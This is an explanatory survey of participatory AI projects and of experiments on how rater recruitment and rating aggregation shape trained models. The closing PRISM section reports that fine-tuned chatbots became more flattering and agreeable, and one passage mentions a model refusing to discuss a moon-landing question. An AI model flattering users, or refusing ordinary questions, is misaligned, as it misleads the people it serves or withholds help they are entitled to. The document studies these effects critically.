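A detailed report on one project can show who made each decision, which a count of published papers usually cannot. Three such reports come from work with communities. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people involved in a food donation service designed a rule for sharing out the food. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) is about Masakhane, the online network for African languages. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a project with delivery workers who wanted to know how an app was calculating their pay.

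The other two reports come from AI companies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that a sample of Americans wrote. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the rules the company sets for its models.

| Project | Who started it | Who took part, and the recruitment route | What participants decided | Who had the final say |
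|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | University researchers and a nonprofit that wanted an algorithm | 24 staff, volunteers, donors and recipients; mostly an email to the nonprofit's contacts | How to weigh eight factors, and how many votes each group got | The nonprofit's dispatchers |
| Masakhane | People at an African machine learning school | Over 400 people; meetups, universities, social media, press | Languages, data, research questions, meeting agendas | The contributors, for their own models |
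| Shipt pay audit | Workers who were organising their colleagues | 201 workers; online forums and word of mouth | Organisers chose the questions and the tool; workers chose whether to send pay records | Organisers and researchers over the audit, Shipt over pay |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and a nonprofit | 1,002 American adults; a survey company | Which principles to propose and support | The researchers over the principles, Anthropic over its products |
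| Collective alignment | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | How to rank answers that OpenAI had prepared | OpenAI |

### A food donation service in Pittsburgh

At the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue, a shop or canteen reports surplus food that will soon expire, a dispatcher chooses a pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and dispatchers tended to pick recipients they had used recently. As a result, 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would save time and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against a volunteer's driving time.

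Two of the researchers had worked with the nonprofit before, which helped the team get access. Staff emailed their contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived while checking that the group was varied. They took five to eight participants each from recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. All three employees who oversaw the matching also took part. There were 24 participants but 23 models, because one couple worked together. Everyone was white except one Asian participant, and 14 of the 16 people who answered an optional survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

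Lee and colleagues did not recruit the people who eat the food. They explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for these clients, for privacy reasons, and that clients usually do not know how the food reaches them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for the clients. These staff know their clients well, but they also have an interest in their own organisation getting more food, which clients may not share.

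The researchers chose the eight factors from earlier interviews with people involved in the service. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get a donation. From these choices, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor:

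score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + … + β₈ × donation type

A higher score means the person would probably prefer that recipient. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five kept his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers on new pairs, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Having this choice gave him real control, since an engineer looking only at accuracy would have overruled him.

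When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda rule, an old voting method, then combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, each model gives m − 1 points to the recipient it ranks first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to none for the last. The recipient with the most points in total comes first.

Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors ranked their own group last or joint last, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The members of each group share its votes equally, so each of the three employees has about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight recipient organisations has three.

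Recruiting 80 recipient organisations instead of eight would therefore not have given recipients more influence, because the group would still have had 24 votes, or 0.3 per organisation. Better recruitment could have made those votes more typical of recipients in general, but increasing recipients' influence would have required changing the weights.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' real decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas (a median poverty rate of 21.6%, up from 18.3%) and slightly shortened the median trip, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

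The more even spread cannot be credited to participation, because choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. Any software that considers every recipient each time will spread food more widely than a dispatcher working from memory. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' priorities had an effect, since random choice reflects where the recipients are. However, Lee and colleagues do not report a version using only the three employees' models, so it is unclear what the other 20 models changed. The simulation also left out some practical limits on the dispatchers, such as whether a volunteer would accept the trip.

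Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but one employee questioned this after seeing the volunteers' models. One volunteer learned that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, and trusted the nonprofit less afterwards. Most participants said that taking part made them trust both the algorithm and the nonprofit more.

Dispatchers still made the final decision. The software showed them the twelve highest-ranked recipients and how each group had ranked them, and one employee said she might use the group rankings to break a tie. Almost all participants liked having a person decide, because a dispatcher may know things that the eight factors leave out. But a dispatcher who picks the ninth recipient on the list overrides the vote, and the design doesn't require the dispatcher to explain why.

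Lee and colleagues describe real-world use as their next step. *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge's later description of the nonprofit's software, mentions a feature that suggests recipients based partly on how long they have waited for a donation. This feature also leaves the decision to people, but Ridge doesn't mention models built by participants. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that 412 Food Rescue has adopted another research algorithm's recommendations on when to notify volunteers. The nonprofit was therefore willing to use algorithms from outside researchers, and it chose which ones to use.

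### Translation systems built by their speakers

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. It needed to recruit because African researchers were few and scattered. In 2018, only five of 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five main conferences on language technology were African. The founders first recruited people at the school, meetups and universities, then reached others through Twitter, conference workshops and press coverage.

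The Masakhane network asked for no qualifications because few people in sub-Saharan Africa can attend university. It offered tutorials that ran on Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, and published its meeting notes so that people could miss a week without dropping out. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could learn to train a model. *RelAItionship Building* lists Masakhane among the few projects that did not clearly separate researchers from participants.

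The network's papers reflect this. *Masakhane* (2020) lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and represents the whole community.

The people who did the work had most of the control. Thirty-three participants contributed the network's 46 benchmarks, which are models with published test scores that later researchers can try to beat. They chose the languages they valued most, including 16 that a survey of language technology classes as "left behind". Others decided what data to collect. A group of Nigerians translated their own religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

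The available text limited their choices. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of translations that a religious organisation had produced for missionary work. To test the models on other subjects, 11 volunteers corrected 707 translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and from TED talks. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

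| Language | Score on religious text | Score on COVID-19 survey | Score on TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

For the survey and the talks, the reference was the model's translation after a volunteer had corrected it. This should raise the model's score, since a translation the volunteer left unchanged would score perfectly. Dendi scored 0.3, so the volunteer rewrote almost everything. Judged only by the automatic score on religious text, the Dendi and Pidgin models would have seemed about equally good, and both usable.

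Here participants found a failure that nobody could have found without speakers of the language. The numbers are rough, however, because each language had only 39 survey sentences and usually one person corrected them. When two people corrected the same Hausa translations, their results agreed only moderately. Nekoto and colleagues also had no models built by outsiders for comparison, so the scores do not show that participation improved the translations.

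Open recruitment was also biased, because a network run on Slack and GitHub reaches people with internet access and some confidence in English or with computers. In a voluntary survey of 37 members, most were undergraduates. Damara speakers who came to the sessions may have had a say in which phrases to include, but probably not in the network's agenda. Nekoto and colleagues treat the number and variety of participants as a measure of success. The network did very well on that measure, but the measure does not show whether the 257,000 speakers of Dendi wanted what one or two enthusiasts built for them.

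Google Cloud also gave the network a grant for training models on the larger datasets. Members picked the languages according to their own interests, and there is no sign that Google chose them. But the network could not have trained all of these models on its own computers, so its independence depended partly on Google's continued support.

### Delivery workers investigate their pay

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, had a contracted workforce of about 200,000 people. Until 2020 it paid them by a published formula:

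pay per order = $5 + 7.5% of the value of the order

That spring Shipt began testing a new pay system without publishing the formula. The company said pay under it would reflect the effort an order took. Some workers thought the system had cut their pay, but no individual worker could prove it from a few payslips.

Workers had begun to investigate before any researcher arrived. Organisers working with the nonprofit Coworker.org were asking colleagues for screenshots of their pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. *The Shipt Calculator*, a short guide from the Dutch research organisation Waag, names Willy Solis of the Gig Workers Collective as the leader of the audit. In the summer of 2020 the organisers met the researchers, who offered to automate the typing.

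The organisers made several of the main choices. The researchers suggested a website or a text-message service, and the organisers chose text messages because many workers had no desktop computer. The organisers also asked workers about their worries and brought the answers to online meetings. There, they and the researchers agreed on five research questions, including how many workers had lost money and whether some lost more than others. They also agreed that workers should get something back, so anyone who sent at least ten orders could ask what their average pay was and what they would have earned under the old formula.

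The organisers also recruited the participants, through social media, workers' forums and word of mouth. They wanted colleagues to see the tool as part of a campaign as well as a study. By October, 201 workers had sent in 5,684 orders. Calacci and Pentland removed misread screenshots and workers with fewer than ten orders, among other exclusions, which left 5,271 orders from 140 people.

The old pay formula made the analysis unusually strong because it removed the need for a comparison group. Each screenshot showed the order's value, so the researchers could calculate exactly what the old formula would have paid for the same work. One order worth $187.55 would have paid $19.07, but the worker received $14.00.

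Average pay rose by $0.57 per order under the new system, but 41% of the workers earned less on average, and half of those lost at least 10%. The losses were consistent from week to week, so they were not just bad luck. The overall average alone would have supported the company's account. The share of workers who lost pay became clear only after they pooled their records. Waag's guide reverses this finding, stating that the change cut pay for most workers and raised it for a minority.

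Coworker.org's own report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, gives the same figure, 41%, for 213 workers. The result does not seem to depend on which records the researchers removed, but it may well depend on which workers sent in records. If workers who had lost money were twice as likely to reply to the organisers' posts, a true share of about 26% would show up as 41% among those who replied, by the same formula as for the housing office's invitations. The audit proves that the new system cut some workers' pay, but it cannot show how many of the 200,000 were affected.

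Workers and organisers had much, but not all, of the control over the audit and none over the pay system. Some Shipt workers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, on 15 October 2020, demanding to know how the new system worked. Calacci and Pentland report no concession from the company. Organisers could export combined figures from the audit, but only the researchers had full access to the data, and workers did not own it collectively. When the paper came out, no group of workers had used the tool without a researcher's help.

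### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called the "constitution". A model then compares pairs of answers using principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and the developers train the chatbot on the model's choices. The constitution is an obvious place for the public to contribute, because anyone can read its principles and propose new ones.

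The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had been trying out ways for the public to influence AI. Its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the partnership with Anthropic as a pilot of one such method. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools could not balance the sample by race.

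The researchers also excluded people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public. The researchers assumed this would not distort the results much. But the excluded people may be more worried about AI or more easily misled by it, and matching the sample on age and income cannot correct for that.

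Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that participants saw an invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

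The researchers then made many decisions in turning the votes into a constitution. They removed duplicates, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They also removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model a way to do so. This was a sensible technical reason, but it meant that participants could influence only what this training method could change.

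The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of group A who agreed multiplied by the share of group B who agreed. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is about 0.77. If 95% and 40% agree, it is 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the new constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

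*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The score offers some protection, because a group that makes up a third of participants can block a statement that the other two-thirds like. But it protects only groups whose votes differ enough for the software to find them. Suppose ten disabled participants all reject a statement that everyone else supports. Even if all ten were among the 386 people in the smaller group, 97% of that group would still agree, and the statement would pass easily.

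About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers, clear language and adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions and compared them.

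| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (% right) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% right) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, a type of rating also used in chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. They label the score "harmfulness" in their table but treat it as harmlessness in their text, so the direction of the difference is also slightly uncertain.

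The bias test uses questions that lack the information for a confident answer to measure whether the model relies on a stereotype. The biggest improvement was in disability bias, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. On political questions, the public's model matched the opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often.

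It was more direct about facts than the other model. It explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. It also advised against legalising murder, a subject the other model was more likely to refuse to discuss.

This is strong evidence that changing the constitution can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence about recruitment. Anthropic's constitution came from a small team that borrowed from human rights documents and other companies' rules, so the two texts differed in much more than who wrote them. To test the effect of recruitment, researchers would need to compare constitutions from two groups that were recruited differently but followed the same process, much as experiments on preference feedback compare different raters. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each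 constitution, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

The researchers also did not directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles. The following year, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle in their constitutions. When two principles conflicted, the researchers left the model to balance them. A participant who voted for both free expression and the protection of vulnerable people therefore had no say in which should take priority, although people are most likely to disagree about such conflicts.

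Participants had a good deal of influence over the text but no say in how it was used. Anthropic could adopt or ignore the public's ideas. The project gave participants no vote on whether the company should sell the resulting model, and no role after their session ended.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document of rules for its models. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August it published a fuller exercise, again with about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI does not say how it recruited them.

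OpenAI chose questions on which people might reasonably disagree and prepared four answers to each. Each participant was given between five and 20 questions. For each question, they ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. Participants did not read or vote on the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers using the written rules in the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, that is nearly five of the six pairs in each set of four answers, compared with three on average for random guessing.

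This result may overstate public support for the rules. The model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that a different model could interpret the same rules differently. The result also depends on the questions. Asking only easy questions would produce more agreement, and asking only about erotica would probably produce less.

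People disagreed with the rules mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the change would increase agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The automated method missed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. OpenAI still expects the automated method to matter more as the exercise grows, because nobody could read the comments of a million people.

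OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed some and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. Reviewers considered risks that a person ranking single answers would not see, such as mass political persuasion aimed at particular groups. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the danger that users would become emotionally dependent. OpenAI says a proposal is less likely to be adopted the higher it reaches in the Model Spec's order of authority, which places the company's rules above the wishes of developers and users.

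These concerns are reasonable, since ten million tailored answers about a political candidate could sway an election, though a single answer may be harmless. But OpenAI could have put the concerns to the participants and asked them to think again. It did not show them the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the work. The exercise therefore didn't test whether the company's reasons would have persuaded the people who had disagreed with the rules.

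Among the four levels of participation, this is consultation. It is more open than most, because OpenAI released the participants' responses for others to study, and it led to changes in the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". But participants received information only about the answers in front of them, and the company made every decision. Practitioners in commercial labs described a similar arrangement in *Going public*.

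### Does recruitment explain the differences?

The two companies had the samples closest to a cross-section of a population, but they kept the final decision. Masakhane took whoever turned up and let them decide most things. A balanced sample is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for participants to have control. Open recruitment is not sufficient either, since the Moral Machine's millions of visitors had no say in the design of any car.

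In all five cases, the owner had the final say. The nonprofit ran the donation service, Masakhane's members ran their network, Shipt ran its pay system, and Anthropic and OpenAI ran their models. This is true almost by definition, because owning something largely means having the right to decide about it. Ownership does not explain why some owners let participants decide much more than others did.

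Who sets the question seems to affect participants' control more than how many people are recruited. Masakhane's members chose what to work on, and Shipt's organisers had their own question before they met a researcher. Anthropic's participants could add statements, so they could raise accessibility, which the company's own constitution had barely covered. OpenAI's participants could write comments, but only about situations the company had selected. The two company samples were about the same size, so the difference in what participants could raise came from the format, not the number recruited.

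Funding is less clearly related to who controlled the design. Google Cloud helped pay for Masakhane's models but, as far as the paper shows, did not direct the work. Public research money and private foundations paid for WeBuildAI, where a dispatcher could override the vote. Funding may have more influence on which projects begin, but a comparison of projects that did begin cannot show that.

Recruitment affects control when participants can write the rules. At 412 Food Rescue, participants gave the staff 46% of the votes and the clients none. If clients had taken part and the others had agreed to give them 20%, with every other group giving up a fifth of its share, the staff would have had 37%. In the company exercises, by contrast, recruiting different people could have changed the advice but not how much power came with it.

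It can take many more participants to put pressure on an owner than to document a problem. Records from 140 Shipt workers were enough to show that some people's pay had fallen. But the 201 who sent records made up about one in 1,000 of the company's workforce, and Shipt would hardly notice if they all stopped work. The Norwegian and Swedish unions could bargain because their members included many of the people an employer depended on. Doubling the number of people on strike may decide the outcome, whereas doubling a survey sample of 1,000 adds only a little precision.

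Five cases are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right, because the projects differ in recruitment, ownership, funding and purpose all at once, and several combinations of causes would fit them equally well. They are also well-known projects that finished and produced a paper or an announcement, and the people who ran them wrote the main account of each. If a donor had stopped attending the WeBuildAI sessions because they seemed pointless, the published account would give only a change of schedule as the reason.

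The cases lack a comparison in which only one thing changes. An organisation could give two panels the same powers but recruit one from its contact list and the other from the people it serves. It could then give one of the panels a binding vote. Lee and colleagues planned something close to the first comparison. They wanted to bring food pantry clients into the next version of a process that already had a voting rule.

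## Experiments that change whose judgements train a model

Recruiting different people changes a trained model only if they would judge the same things differently and the training method carries that difference into the model. Suppose a website is building a filter for toxic comments. People in group A would flag one comment 80% of the time, and people in group B would flag it 20% of the time. The developers draw five annotators at random from a large pool and label the comment "toxic" if at least three of them flag it.

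If group A makes up a share p of the pool, a randomly chosen annotator flags the comment with probability

q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

If the annotators decide independently, the chance that at least three of the five flag it is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Group A's share of the pool | Chance that one annotator flags the comment | Chance of a "toxic" label with five annotators | With 25 annotators |
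|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 89% | 99.5% |

Majority voting exaggerates imbalances in the pool. When A is a tenth of the pool, about a quarter of annotators would flag the comment, but only about one in nine panels of five would. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the labels more consistent but removes more of the minority's view. If the developers kept every vote instead, the filter could learn that about a quarter of people object to the comment.

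### From preferences to a chatbot

Chatbots often learn from preference feedback, raters' choices between two answers, instead of labels. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer))

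The changes are relative to the model before training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers choose β, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Suppose the choice is between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and a share q of the comparisons favour the blunt one. If training fits the comparisons perfectly, it multiplies the odds of the blunt answer over the gentle one by

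(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Suppose group A prefers the blunt answer 80% of the time, group B prefers it 20% of the time, and the untrained model gives the blunt and gentle answers equally often. If A makes up 10% of the raters, the trained model gives the blunt answer 26% of the time when β is 1, 11% of the time when β is 0.5, and about three times in 100,000 when β is 0.1. If A makes up 90% of the raters, the model gives the gentle answer at these same rates.

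Real training does not fit the comparisons perfectly, so the last figure is an extreme case. But it shows that a preference expressed in a quarter of the comparisons can almost disappear from a model, depending on a setting raters never see.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Real groups rarely disagree as sharply as A and B. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies of how annotators' backgrounds relate to their labels. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators' backgrounds were related to how they labelled toxic language. Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic than other annotators do. But Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between men and women on four labelling tasks.

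Collective Constitutional AI could not show whether such differences affect a model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to doing so.

The researchers recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and removed about a quarter of them for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too fast. The remaining 1,095 each rated five of a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. They rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The chatbot had no safety filter, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so that the responses would vary.

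For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of different sizes. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Groups compared | Quality | How the groups' own ratings differed | Difference between the trained models |
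|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | Black participants had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher rating | −0.035 |

All three differences between the trained models were statistically significant. The first means that about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware when the model was trained on liberals' ratings. Training on one quality did not carry over to the other. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness.

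The differences in the groups' own ratings are smaller than they may sound. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the figure is a difference in odds. If women called a response toxic 50% of the time, 18% lower odds would mean that men did so about 45% of the time. Odds 44% higher would raise 50% to 59%.

Conservative and Black participants gave the responses higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that DPO learns from the gap between a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer, so a group that rates every answer highly does not teach the model what makes some answers better.

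The lower score may also be due to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard for emotional awareness could be closer to that of white or liberal participants. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but two experts cannot represent all the groups in the study. The score therefore does not show that Black participants would have found the model trained on their judgements less aware of their feelings, and finding out would require asking them to use it.

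The small number of raters is another weakness. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models trained on their feedback learned from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Using seven models makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model, but all seven learned from the same people, and a different 138 might have produced a different gap. The researchers could estimate how much the gap depends on who was sampled by splitting one group in half at random, training a model on each half and measuring how much the two models differ.

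Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whose judgements developers use. The measured effects are modest, three to five points on a 100-point scale.

### Counting the ratings

Ali and colleagues also processed the same raters' ratings in different ways. These are the changes in toxicity compared with the models before fine-tuning.

| How the researchers processed the ratings | Change in toxicity |
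|---|---|
| Kept every rating, on a five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Kept every rating except neutral ones, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Used the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. That difference, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The training method mattered even more. In models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another method reduced it by only 0.020.

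Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That is plausible, but the methods also used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 training examples, while majority voting gave one for each of the 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones left about 260. A model trained on so few examples could easily change less, even if disagreement carried no useful information.

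Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because it also leaves one rating per response, and it did much better. Majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater, possibly because, with about three raters and five possible ratings, there was often no majority and the researchers broke ties at random. An average keeps some information from every rater. If three people choose 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, while a random tie-break could give 1 or 5.

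Recruiters and engineers therefore both affect whose judgements train a model. A company could recruit a balanced group of raters and then discard much of what they said by using a voting rule to combine their answers.

### What a group says about a person

In Ali and colleagues' study, members of the same group also disagreed with one another about toxicity, so one white participant's rating, for example, was a poor guide to another's. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

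The ecological fallacy is the assumption that each member of a group resembles the group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much knowing an annotator's group improves predictions of their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, who had each labelled 22 comments on average. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate final part for each annotator. A second version added a part for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra parts, but with annotators assigned to groups at random.

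Adding real gender groups to the model did not significantly improve its accuracy. On a score out of 100, the basic model got 62.2 for women, the version with gender got 62.3, and the version with random groups got 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with large language models. Fine-tuning them on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but fine-tuning on each annotator's earlier annotations helped by a relatively large margin.

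These results weaken the case for treating any one recruit as representative of a group, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that the mix of recruits affects a model. Orlikowski and colleagues compared their group information with a model that had already learned from each person's own labels. If developers already know how someone labelled 22 comments, that person's gender may add nothing. But a recruiter choosing among strangers has no earlier labels, and the researchers accept that groups can serve as a first guess.

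Small differences between groups can also change many labels. Suppose that group A would flag a borderline comment as toxic 55% of the time and group B 45%. Someone who guessed an annotator's answer from their group would be right only 55% of the time. But if A's share of the pool rises from 10% to 90%, the chance that a majority of a five-person panel labels the comment toxic rises from 43% to 57%. Across 10,000 such comments, about 1,500 more would be labelled toxic.

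The content being judged matters too. Orlikowski and colleagues used comments that were toxic in many different ways, and they expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups in question. Goyal and colleagues' finding about attacks on people's own groups fits this expectation, as does the gap between men and women in Ali and colleagues' study, where every prompt concerned gender.

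For a recruiter, demographic quotas are therefore a cheap but crude way of getting different judgements.

### A worldwide pool and a personal model

Most collections of preference feedback contain little information about the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) therefore surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. The participants then talked to chatbots about subjects of their own choice, including their values and controversial topics. In the first round of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four of the study's 21 models. The dataset links each of its 68,371 ratings to a profile of the person who gave it.

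The researchers recruited about 300 people in each of Britain and the United States to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all participants had to speak English.

The survey suggests that recruitment matters most for questions on which participants disagree. Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and scores spread widely on both sides. Replacing half the participants would probably not change the first result much, but it could change the second.

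Participants also chose what to talk about, and their choices varied somewhat with their background. Recruitment can therefore affect a model through the questions in its training data as well as the ratings. For example, if nobody asks a chatbot about eviction, its training data will contain no ratings of answers about eviction, however balanced the group of raters is.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back for *PRISM-X*, and 530 returned. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which.

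| Chatbot | How often participants chose its first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings and adapted to the participant's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Using the whole group's ratings brought most of the improvement, and adapting the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. The researchers did not find that people's contradictory preferences pulled the shared model in directions that suited nobody, which they had thought might happen.

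That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train one model on a diverse group. However, the experiment didn't include a model trained on a narrow group, such as 1,500 American graduates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the raters' diversity and how much would have come from extra feedback from anyone. The people who returned had also supplied some of the training data, and they may have been unusually fond of chatbots.

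Much of what people rewarded had little to do with their values. When participants chose a first answer, each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers. These models also scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale for flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend, traits that participants also tended to prefer. Once the researchers accounted for length, the shared model lost much of its advantage, but the adapted model kept a significant lead.

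Recruiting a wider range of raters does not solve this problem if all of them like flattery at first. The developers asked which answer people preferred during a short conversation, but someone who prefers a flattering answer then may not want an adviser who flatters them for years. Asking a different question or running a longer trial might change the model more than recruiting different raters would.
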